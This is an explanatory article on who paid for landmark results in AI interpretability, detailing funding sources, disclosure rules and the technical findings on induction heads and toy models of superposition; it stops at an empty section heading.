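# Who paid for the landmark results in AI interpretability

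## What does it mean to say who paid for a research result?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internals. A neural network is a large arrangement of simple numerical units. Developers don't write its rules by hand but set up a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

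Most interpretability work now concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers. Its components read these lists and add to them, layer by layer. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are called its activations. Components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens before it and copies over a mixture of their information. Because every component adds its output to a shared running total, researchers can often isolate what a single head contributed, or switch it off and see what changes.

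A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that a passage is in French. The network often represents it as a direction in the activations rather than as a single unit. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out one task together. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a model that can continue "ABABA" with "B" because some attention heads search for an earlier "A" while others attend to whatever followed it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into algorithms of this sort. Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared in a series of online articles by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020. It now names a community as well as a method.

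Eight results from this field are among its best known:

- Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns, as in the "ABABA" case.
- Toy models of superposition are small networks that show how a model can hold more features than it has units.
- The indirect-object-identification circuit is the set of heads with which a small language model works out who receives something in a sentence.
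- The analyses of grokking explain why some networks suddenly generalise long after they have memorised their training data.
- Activation steering changes a model's output by adding a chosen direction to its activations.
- Representation engineering is a broader programme for reading and controlling concepts in the same way.
- Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that split activations into separate features.
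- Attribution graphs trace which features led to a particular output.

The resources needed for interpretability research vary widely. One researcher can train a tiny network to add numbers and then study how it does so. Extracting features from a model with billions of parameters requires someone to have built the model and to give researchers access to its internals.

### Four kinds of payer

The money is usually sorted into four categories. Lab budgets are what companies that build AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, spend on their own staff and computers. Philanthropic grants come from foundations and from funds that pool donations. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes much smaller grants, many to individuals. Academic funds include university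 salaries, doctoral stipends, government research grants and university computing. The last category is independent researchers, who aren't employed by any institution.

"Independent" is not a funding category, because it describes a researcher's employment and leaves the source of money open. One researcher listed as "Independent" might live on savings from an earlier job, while another lives on a one-year grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The first paid for the research personally, but philanthropy funded the second. Counting both as self-funded would exaggerate how much researchers themselves contributed to funding the field.

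Training programmes also make it harder to say who paid. MATS pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors and pays them a stipend. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key point of entry for people who come to interpretability from outside machine learning, and note that it is supported by a charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. A MATS participant may have no employer and no personal grant, yet still live on donated money that has passed through two or three organisations. Saphra and Wiegreffe also report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good per dollar, have given out millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability.

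### Direct payer, capital and borrowed inputs

"Who paid?" combines several questions. The direct payer covers the authors' salaries or stipends and the computing for a given paper. The direct payer's capital comes from investors and customers if it is a company, donors if it is a foundation, and taxpayers if it is a public research council. Borrowed inputs are models, tools, methods or training that the authors relied on and someone else financed. When a publicly funded doctoral student studies a technology company's free model, the direct payer is public and the borrowed input is corporate, so reporting only one would be misleading.

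The word "result" also needs care, because an idea may pass through several papers. In activation patching, for example, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to find out which ones matter. Neel Nanda's popular guide to the field credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. Funding the 2022 work was therefore not the same as funding the invention. It makes sense to distinguish between the first statement of an idea, the landmark paper that made it widely known, and later extensions to larger models, since each can have a different funder.

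### A worked example

This example and its figures are invented. Three people write a paper about a language model that a company has released for free. The first author works for that company and spends three months on the project, at $30,000 a month. The second is a doctoral student on a public grant, who spends nine months at $4,000 a month. The third is an independent researcher on a philanthropic grant, who spends six months at $9,000 a month. Their salaries come to $90,000, $36,000 and $54,000, or $180,000 in total. The company spent $1.82 million training the model. The experiments cost little enough to ignore.

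| Way of counting | Company | Public grant | Philanthropic grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| By authors | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| By salary cost | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| By salary plus the whole cost of the model | 95.5% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| By salary plus a thousandth of the cost of the model | 50.5% | 19.8% | 29.7% |

The last row assumes that a thousand papers used the model and splits its cost evenly among them. The company's share falls from nearly everything in the row above to about half in this one, although the research is the same. If a second company had released the model, the combined corporate share in the third row would still be 95.5%, but the first author's employer would account for only 4.5%.

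None of these counts is simply wrong. Counting authors is crude but requires only the title page. Counting salaries is closer to what most people mean by paying for research, but it requires data on pay and working time, which authors rarely publish. Including the whole cost of a model is hard to defend if the company would have trained it anyway, but leaving that cost out ignores that the paper could not exist without the model. For real papers, it seems better to list borrowed inputs separately than to include them in a percentage.

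Counting the sources of a company's capital can change the shares again. If a philanthropist had supplied a third of the company's money, tracing the salaries back to their origin would raise the philanthropic share from 30% to about 47%. Whether to count an investment that may earn a return the same way as a grant is a matter of definition.

### What evidence there is

Outsiders have to piece the answer together, and the most direct source is the funding statement that some authors print at the end of a paper. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists adopt AI models, credits Microsoft, Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, research credits from OpenAI, and computing at MIT. But it gives no amounts, and a reader cannot work out who paid for what.

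Almost every paper lists its authors' affiliations, but these can differ from where the authors worked when they did the research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists authors from companies, universities and non-profits, including one whose only listed affiliation is MATS. A footnote explains that another author, listed under Anthropic, did the work before joining. Without the footnote, readers would have credited the wrong employer. The paper also states that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put the review together "on behalf of Schmidt Sciences", a philanthropic body. This suggests a commission, but the statement doesn't include the amount or the recipients.

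The remaining sources help only a little. Author-contribution notes record who ran the experiments and who gave advice, which makes it easier to judge whose salary mattered most, but they seldom mention pay. Grant databases list recipients and amounts, but funders usually write the entries before any paper exists, and the entries never cover personal savings. Company announcements give the size of an investment round, but almost never a research team's budget.

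### Which conferences require disclosure

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the rules on disclosing funding differ even among the three largest. NeurIPS was asking authors about funding in 2020, before any of the eight landmark papers appeared. NeurIPS (2026) requires a funding statement in the final version of every accepted paper. The statement must cover third-party money and support over the previous 36 months, including staff, hardware and cloud computing. NeurIPS also asks authors to report their use of computing, though part of that report is optional.

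ICML bars acknowledgments and grant numbers from submissions to keep reviewing anonymous, and its 2026 author instructions do not ask for a funding statement afterwards. For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires a statement on the use of AI tools but not on funding, and it lists sponsorship only as a suggested topic for an optional ethics statement. Some other venues are stricter. According to *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024), the 2023 edition of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, required detailed funding disclosure, and the journal PLOS ONE asks authors whether their funders played any role in the research.

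Even under the NeurIPS rule, a team of only company staff could comply without naming a funder. The funding question concerns third parties, and an employer is not obviously one. Under NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement*, authors also need not declare an organisation as a competing interest if they have already listed it as their primary affiliation.

Conference rules also don't apply to work that appears elsewhere. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 the mechanistic interpretability community shared most of its research on blogs, forums and chat servers, and rarely in academic venues. For much of the relevant period, then, no one could require a funding statement for most of this work.

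### How complete are funding acknowledgments?

Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined acknowledgments at ten leading AI conferences. They found that 61% of papers from 2018 to 2022 named a funder, with 10% naming a large technology company and 51% a public or non-profit body. In machine learning, 53% of papers named no funder. They label such papers "not funded", which cannot be literally true, since someone must have supported the work. The machine learning figure covers only ICML and ICLR, because the database did not include NeurIPS. The researchers treat acknowledgments as a lower bound on funding, and point out that their method shows less industry involvement than a count of affiliations would.

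The best evidence on what it means when a paper names no funder comes from cancer research, a field far from AI interpretability. Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016), in *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, read 7,510 cancer papers with at least one author based in the UK and found a named funder in 52.1% of them. They also wrote to a sample of authors who had named none. Among 49 replies about papers with no acknowledgments section, 61% said that the employer had paid, 21% that the work had needed no funding, and 18% that there had been an outside funder. Among 28 replies about papers that had acknowledgments but no funder, half said that the employer had paid and about 14% that there had been an outside funder. Grassano and colleagues estimate that authors had left out an external funder in under 3% of the whole sample, which is roughly one in sixteen of the papers that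 named no funder.

When a paper names no funder, the employer is a reasonable first guess. But the evidence for that guess is 77 emails about cancer research. The guess also fails for independent researchers, who are unusually common in interpretability. They have no employer, so savings, a small grant or a stipend could equally have paid for their work.

Studies of papers with known funders suggest that authors often fail to report their funding accurately. In *Funding Reporting Compliance in Metadata of Published Articles*, Mijatović, Pina and colleagues checked 209,635 articles funded by European or American public grants. Only 57.3% had an accurate funding declaration, though accuracy improved over the years. The test was strict because authors had to give the right grant number as well as the agency. In an older study cited by Grassano and colleagues, researchers funded by Australia's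 medical research council acknowledged it in 75% of their papers.

Authors also sometimes acknowledge grants that did not fund the research in the paper. *On the Reliability of Funding Acknowledgements as Research Data* reports a survey of astronomers whose papers acknowledged grants from the US National Science Foundation. Only 71.4% said that the foundation had funded the research in the paper. Databases introduce further errors. Web of Science, a large index of publications, gave a different number of funders from the paper itself in 32% of the cases that Grassano and colleagues compared. In one paper, the authors stated that nobody had funded their study but disclosed their institutions' other sponsors, and the index recorded all of those sponsors as funders. Reading the paper's own funding statement is slower than using a database but clearly safer.

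### Grades of evidence

Because of these weaknesses, every claim about who paid should carry a grade. A payer is documented if a source, such as a funding statement or a grant record that describes the project, ties the money to the work. Meeting this standard doesn't mean that anyone has audited the spending, as the astronomers' answers show. A payer is inferred if it is identified from who employed the authors. Saphra and Wiegreffe, for example, thank many colleagues but name no funder, so one infers that Harvard, the University of Washington and the research institute Ai2 paid them. If no source settles the matter, the payer is unknown, even when there is a plausible guess.

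The answers for each of the eight results fit in a small table. The example below covers the invented paper and two other made-up works, an earlier thesis that first stated the idea and a later company study that applied it to a much larger model.

| Stage | Direct payer | Capital behind it | Borrowed inputs | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement (thesis) | Public grant | Taxpayers | None | Documented |
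| Landmark paper (three authors) | Company, public grant, philanthropic grant | Investors, taxpayers, donors | The company's free model | Documented for the two grants, inferred for the company |
| Later extension (company study) | Company | Investors | The method from the thesis and the landmark paper | Inferred |

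## Who paid for the discovery of induction heads?

Anthropic paid for the discovery itself. Its researchers first described induction heads in December 2021, and in March 2022 they published the paper that made them well known. But the approach grew out of earlier work at OpenAI, and university, government and philanthropic money paid for much of the later research that has narrowed the paper's main claim.

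### How an induction head works

Take a text in which B follows A, and A then appears again further on: A B … A. To continue with B, a model has to look up what came after the earlier A. Two attention heads in different layers do this together:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies information from each token to the next one. The numbers at B now include a record that A came just before it.
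2. An induction head, in a later layer, compares the current A with these records and finds the match at B.
3. The induction head attends to B and copies it forward, which makes the model more likely to output B.

A head can set its attention using only the information stored at the two positions it compares. Without the record from the first step, nothing at B would connect it to A, so ordinary single-layer transformers don't form induction heads. If *x*ᵢ is the current token, the induction head attends strongly to an earlier position *j* when *x*ⱼ₋₁ = *x*ᵢ, and its output then promotes *x*ⱼ.

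The rule works for any A and B, so the head doesn't need to have learned which words usually go together. Researchers test whether a head follows the rule by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice. The head passes if, during the second copy, it attends to the token that should come next (prefix matching) and raises that token's probability (copying). In ordinary text, the rule helps a model finish a name such as "The Dursleys" once the name has appeared. But in the opening of *Harry Potter*, models that have just acquired induction heads get worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times it appeared earlier.

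### The claim about in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use what is in its input without any change to its weights, the internal numbers set in training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most of this ability in transformers of every size. Because literal copying could hardly explain so much, the hypothesis relied on a looser version of the rule, in which a head matches something similar to A and predicts something similar to B. They found examples of such heads, including one in a 13-billion-parameter model that passed the random-sequence test and also attended to the corresponding words when the same text appeared in English, French and German.

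To measure in-context learning, they compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. Early in training, the gap in prediction error, or loss, was below 0.15 nats (a logarithmic unit). It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, then hardly changed. A 0.4-nat gap means that, on average, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

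Induction heads formed in the same window. The curve of loss over training also has a small bump there, called the "induction bump". Everywhere else the curve falls more and more slowly. One-layer models had neither the bump nor the heads, and they never developed much in-context learning.

Timing alone can't show that the heads caused the improvement, because something else may have formed at the same moment. Olsson and colleagues had better evidence for small models. They switched off attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times, and measured the effect on the model. In "attention-only" models, which lack MLP layers (the components that process each token separately), almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. The team also altered the architecture so that a single head could mix in information about the preceding token. One-layer models with this change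 did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it sooner than usual.

Olsson and colleagues had no knockout tests for the large models. A bigger model has more heads to test, and each test takes more compute, so they estimated that the total compute grows with the 1.33 power of model size. A model ten times larger would need about 21 times as much. They claimed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, and rated their evidence for this as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLP layers, and medium and correlational for large models.

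### What the research needed

The study covered 34 models. Twelve were small, with one to six layers, half of them attention-only and half with MLP layers. The researchers trained each on about 10 billion tokens, saving 200 snapshots. Another six ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, with 14 or 15 snapshots each, bringing the total for these eighteen models to nearly 2,500. The remaining sixteen were variants, such as models with the altered architecture and small models trained only on books.

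According to the PDF version of the paper by Olsson and colleagues, the team trained the small models for this investigation, while the six larger ones served several projects at Anthropic. This matters for the cost because training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens. The largest of the small models had about 42 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. The 13-billion-parameter model must have been trained on about 250 billion tokens if, as the researchers estimated, the window in which induction heads formed was 1–2% of its training. On those figures, it took nearly 8,000 times as much computing to train as the largest small model.

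The strongest evidence came from the cheapest models, which were small enough that a university group could probably have trained them. The same group would have struggled to obtain a 13-billion-parameter model with snapshots from throughout its training, and without one there would have been much less evidence for the claim about large models. The knockout tests were the most demanding measurement, but they consisted of many small jobs, each on a single processor, and could often run on the company cluster's spare capacity.

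The paper lists twenty-six authors, all affiliated with Anthropic, but its contribution notes describe a much smaller core group. Catherine Olsson did most of the research, mentored by Chris Olah, who had first noticed the bump in a two-layer model and connected it to in-context learning. Nelson Elhage built the attention-only models and Garcon, the software for reading out a model's internals, and ran the experiments with the altered architecture. Neel Nanda worked with Olah and Olsson on the tests that identify types of heads. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested organising the paper as a series of arguments and collected the data on the books-only models.

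Other staff provided the computing infrastructure. Tom Henighan and Nova DasSarma managed the research cluster, and DasSarma helped when interpretability work needed to run unusual jobs. Most of Anthropic's technical staff had contributed to the system for training models. The authors wrote that all their interpretability research was "enabled by having access to models to study, including large models".

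Neither the acknowledgments nor the contribution notes list a funder, and the team published on its own website, where conference rules did not apply. The notes do link Anthropic's cluster and models directly to the research, so the source of the computing is documented. It is safe to infer from the affiliations that Anthropic also paid the salaries. Because the team had a single employer, counting authors, salaries or computing gives the same answer. Anthropic's investors supplied the capital.

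### From OpenAI's Circuits articles to Anthropic

OpenAI presumably paid for the earlier work on explaining a network through its circuits, since it employed the researchers who led that work. Olah and five co-authors opened the Circuits series in the online journal *Distill*, and it continued into 2021. The series introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability". It dealt with vision models, above all InceptionV1, an existing network that Google researchers had built to recognise images. The researchers traced how simple detectors, for example for curves, combine into detectors for more complex things.

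Olah later moved to Anthropic, where the approach continued. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published on 22 December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues presented their work as the language-model counterpart to the *Distill* series. A forum post titled *transformer circuits* introduced the paper in the same way. The paper contains the first description of induction heads, and its contribution notes credit Olah with discovering them.

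The team started with the simplest possible transformers and rewrote their mathematics as a sum of separate paths from input to output. A model with no attention layers can only learn which token tends to follow which. One attention layer lets it also learn patterns with gaps, where an earlier token changes the odds of what follows the current one. With two layers, heads can build on the output of other heads, and in the small model the team studied, this mainly produced induction heads. Olah later reported that a software error had affected one diagram. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so explaining them as a simple pairing of two heads leaves out a small part of the mechanism.

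The models in this paper were tiny, and almost any research group could have afforded to train them. But Elhage and colleagues noted that experiments on large models had informed their framework, and they thanked the same cluster managers and training teams who are thanked in the 2022 paper. Anthropic again paid directly, so the first statement of the discovery and the landmark paper have the same funder. Only the general approach came from elsewhere.

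### Two outside replications

Olsson and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment and printed two replications with the paper. Adam Scherlis reported the first for Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group funded by donations. Redwood trained its own two-layer attention-only models and found the same pair of heads. Its researchers then replaced each head's attention with an idealised rule and measured how much of the head's contribution to lowering the loss remained, compared with the rise in loss when they removed the head.

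For the previous-token head, a rule that always attends to the token before recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, a rule that attends to exact A B … A matches, or to the first token if there is no match, recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row (A B C … A B, then C) recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained. Some of that may come from looser matching, since Redwood also saw the head copying tokens with similar meanings.

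Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, used the paper's test to look for induction heads in models that anyone could download. Lieberum found likely candidates in GPT-2, which OpenAI had released, and in GPT-Neo, from the open research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI also provided the computing, but it is unknown who covered Lieberum's living costs. The replication shows that an outsider could cheaply check that induction heads exist, once someone else had paid for the models.

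### What later research has confirmed and revised

Nobody seriously disputes that induction heads exist and do the copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong prefix matching in all eight small open models it covers. Removing the top induction head damaged in-context copying, but removing the MLP block in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on artificial sequences, while a model with 3 billion still did somewhat better than chance. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues worked out mathematically how the heads arise in a simplified two-layer transformer and found that the time until one appears grows with the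 square of the input's length. All six authors were at ETH Zürich, a Swiss public university, which suggests that public money paid for the work.

The larger claim has held up less well, mainly because "in-context learning" refers to two abilities. Olsson and colleagues measured whether a model's predictions improve later in a text. Most researchers use the term for few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested both abilities in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task shown in the examples.

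Some heads score highly as both types, so Yin and Steinhardt removed heads of each type while sparing the strongest heads of the other. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing heads at random, while removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially. On the 2022 measure, induction heads mattered more in most of the models. The original finding may therefore be right for that measure but wrong about few-shot learning in large models.

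Yin and Steinhardt also saw many function-vector heads begin as induction heads during training, and they speculated that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested the related idea that a model needs the sudden arrival of induction heads before it can learn tasks whose answers it can't copy. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted, about 32% of the training text. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in a normally trained model. Yet it averaged 19.5% on 34 tasks that require more than copying, against the normal model's 20.6%. When the researchers also kept the correct answer out of the examples, it outperformed the normal model, 22.1% to 15.1%.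 These results weaken the case that the induction bump is a prerequisite for in-context learning in general, although the main comparison used only one training run per condition.

Other results suggest that induction heads have a broader role than copying alone. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words or concepts and matters for translation. When they switched off the ordinary kind, models paraphrased text instead of repeating it word for word. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer of normally trained models. Scores on a set of simple few-shot tasks fell by 15–23%, far more than after random removals. The overlap with function-vector heads may explain part of that drop. They also added repeated snippets to the training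 text, which strengthened induction activity in their models but did not reliably improve few-shot performance. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found that models that reuse layers depend more on induction heads than standard models do, both for few-shot tasks and for predicting later tokens.

The funders of this second wave are much more varied. Kayo Yin held a Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, named after the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who endowed it, while the University of California, Berkeley, presumably paid Jacob Steinhardt. Şahin and colleagues give an unusually complete account of their funding. The US National Science Foundation supported three of the authors, Coefficient Giving funded three (one of whom also had National Science Foundation support), and the Fulbright Program, which the US and Turkish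 governments back, supported Kerem Şahin. Their computing came from a cluster supported by Massachusetts and from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which the US Department of Energy funds. The other three teams' funders can only be inferred from affiliations: Northeastern University for Feucht and colleagues, Dublin City University for Sabry and Belz, and German public institutions and Google for Kapl and colleagues.

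Open models made much of this possible. Yin and Steinhardt used models from OpenAI and Meta, as well as Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI released with snapshots from throughout training. Anthropic's researchers had relied on their employer for such snapshots in 2022, but by 2025 a doctoral student could download them.

| Stage | Direct payer | Capital behind it | Borrowed inputs | Grade of evidence |
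|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits articles (2020–2021) | OpenAI | Investors and donors | Google's InceptionV1 | Inferred |
| First statement: Elhage and colleagues | Anthropic | Investors | The Circuits approach | Documented for computing, inferred for salaries |
| Landmark paper: Olsson and colleagues | Anthropic | Investors | The Circuits approach | Documented for computing, inferred for salaries |
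| Replication by Redwood Research | Redwood Research | Donors | Anthropic's published method | Inferred |
| Replication by Lieberum | EleutherAI for computing | Unknown | GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Anthropic's test | Documented for computing, otherwise unknown |
| Revision: Yin and Steinhardt | Buterin fellowship, UC Berkeley | Donor, university funds | Models from EleutherAI, OpenAI and Meta | Documented for Yin, inferred for Steinhardt |
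| Revision: Şahin and colleagues | Public grants, Coefficient Giving, public computing centres | Taxpayers, donors | EleutherAI's training recipe and text collection | Documented |

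## Who paid for the toy models of superposition?

Anthropic also paid for most of this result, and Harvard presumably paid one important contributor. The underlying idea came earlier, from a Princeton group funded mainly by public agencies and a private foundation. The experiments that made it famous cost so little that almost any research group could have run them.

### One neuron, several meanings

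A network would be easiest to interpret if every neuron (a single unit in a layer) stood for one feature, because researchers could then list its features by going through its neurons. Some vision models come close, with neurons that respond to curves or to cars. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and this seems to be the norm in large language models.

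The superposition hypothesis attributes this to a lack of space. A layer of *m* neurons produces *m* numbers for each input, so it has *m* dimensions, and at most *m* directions can all be at right angles to one another. A network that stores more than *m* features must let some of their directions overlap. This causes interference, so reading off one feature also picks up traces of others. But allowing some overlap lets the network store many more features, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *m*.

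The trade is worthwhile if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two features that share space then rarely interfere with each other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use themselves as an example in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Language models contain information about several of them, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

### The toy model

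Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, which makes the hypothesis hard to test there. Elhage and colleagues instead trained tiny networks on made-up data, so that they knew every feature in advance. The network compresses a list of features and then tries to restore it:

1. The input *x* has *n* numbers, one per feature. Each is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1.
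2. A matrix *W* compresses *x* into *m* numbers, *h* = *Wx*, where *m* is smaller than *n*. Column *W*ᵢ is the direction that stores feature *i*.
3. The same matrix, transposed, expands *h* again: *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*). The bias *b* shifts each output up or down, and ReLU turns negative values into zero.
4. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance *I*ᵢ: *L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)².

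Without the ReLU, the network keeps the *m* most important features and discards the rest. With the ReLU, which features it keeps also depends on how sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and two dimensions. When every feature was always present, it stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

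### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two features, shows why sparsity matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through a version in which each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The network has a single number to store both features.

It could store the first feature exactly and leave out the second. The squared error is then 1 whenever the second feature is present, so the average squared error is *p*.

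The network could instead store the difference, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and read the features back as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). If only the first feature is present, *h* is 1, so the first output is 1 and the ReLU turns the second from −1 into 0. Both outputs are correct. If only the second is present, the same happens in reverse. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel out and both outputs are 0. That happens with probability *p*² and gives a loss of 2, so the average loss is 2*p*².

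Sharing gives a lower error when 2*p*² < *p*, or *p* < 1/2. If each feature is present 5% of the time, ignoring one gives an error of 0.05 and sharing gives 0.005. At 60%, sharing is worse, at 0.72 against 0.6. The comparison is a little unfair to ignoring a feature, since the network could guess that feature's average value, *p*. That would lower the error to *p*(1 − *p*) and the threshold to *p* = 1/3, but sharing would still have a much lower error for rare features. The ReLU is essential to sharing because a purely linear readout of the shared number recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

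### Phase change and feature dimensionality

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on the two-feature problem while varying how important the second feature was (from 0.1 to 10 times the first) and how often features were present (from 100% to 1% of inputs). The second feature was either not represented, shared the dimension with the first, or took up the whole dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, which the researchers call a phase change. Each outcome has its own loss, and the outcome with the lowest loss changes abruptly where two losses cross.

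To measure sharing in larger networks, they defined the dimensionality of feature *i*:

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

Here *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores the feature, and the denominator measures how much all the features, including this one, lie along its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each feature in a pair pointing in opposite directions scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at fractions that match geometric shapes, such as 2/3 for a triangle (three features in two dimensions), 3/4 for a tetrahedron and 2/5 for a pentagon. The researchers suspected that this tidy geometry is partly specific to the toy model.

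### What the research needed

The 400-feature network has 12,400 adjustable numbers (12,000 weights and 400 biases), and the two-feature network has four. The largest model in the induction-heads study had about a million times as many as the 400-feature network. Training the toy networks takes very little computing, even hundreds of times over, and the work didn't require a language model. The main expense was researchers' salaries. According to the contribution notes, Chris Olah suggested the toy model and wrote most of the first draft, Nelson Elhage ran the basic experiments, and the theory developed through conversations among all sixteen authors.

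A university group could easily have afforded the computing for these experiments. Outside researchers replicated many of them from an early draft, using their own code, and two called the results "surprisingly easy to replicate". But repeating an experiment is easier than thinking of it. The team took up the subject to understand neurons in larger models, a problem Olah had already worked on at OpenAI. Academics had published the core idea six years earlier without building this model. The work may have needed people who had encountered the problem in large networks and had time to study tiny ones.

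### Anthropic's share and Harvard's

The title page lists two affiliations, Anthropic and Harvard, without matching them to authors. The Harvard author is evidently Martin Wattenberg. Harvard's engineering school announced in *Trailblazing visualization experts join Harvard faculty* that he would arrive as a professor in fall 2021. The other fifteen authors presumably worked for Anthropic.

Harvard had only one of the sixteen authors, or about 6%, but that author, Wattenberg, was a core research contributor. According to the notes, Wattenberg contributed the method for calculating the exact loss of each two-feature arrangement, the first experiments on correlated features, and a finding about how the geometry changes during training. Wattenberg also drafted some sections.

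"Toy Models of Superposition" thanks dozens of people but, like the induction-heads paper, names no grant or funder. Harvard presumably paid Wattenberg's salary, but it is unknown whether a grant contributed.

Wattenberg probably had a second employer too. In an undated profile, *Martin Wattenberg*, Wattenberg reports being a Harvard professor and a part-time member of PAIR, a Google DeepMind group that works on people and AI. *Martin Wattenberg* on The Org, a website of company staff charts, dates the switch to part-time work at Google to 2021. That is weak evidence, but it fits the Harvard announcement, which described Wattenberg as co-leading PAIR. Google may therefore have paid part of Wattenberg's income in 2022, although nothing ties that money to this paper.

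### Who paid for the replications

Like the induction heads paper, "Toy Models of Superposition" includes invited comments from outside researchers. Almost every kind of funder helped pay for these comments.

Companies presumably paid six of the commenters. Tom McGrath of DeepMind reproduced the main results and solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases. He also found another outcome, in which the network stores both features in the same direction and confuses them. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced several results, so DeepMind and OpenAI, both competitors of Anthropic, spent staff time checking its work. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the start-up Conjecture reported a first attempt to recover superposed features with sparse autoencoders.

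Donors funded another group of researchers. Kshitij Sachan, an intern at Redwood Research, replicated the phase diagrams and found that they change considerably if another function replaces the ReLU. Redwood later published its own theory, based on a quantity called capacity, which Shi and colleagues show to be algebraically identical to feature dimensionality. Spencer Becker-Kahn replicated some of the main graphs while a MATS scholar and a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, then part of Oxford University. Evan Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit funded by donations. Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and Anthropic's Nicholas Schiefer found a way to train toy models whose neurons each represent a single feature.

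Jermyn was an independent researcher, and it is unknown whether savings or a grant covered the work. The same is true of Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic by then and added a comment on a network trained on the board game Othello. Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student at the University of Tübingen, replicated two sections of the paper. Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, explained mathematically why the dimensionalities tend to add up to *m*. Both universities are public, so public money is the most likely source, although a private fellowship like Kayo Yin's is also possible.

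### The idea's academic origin

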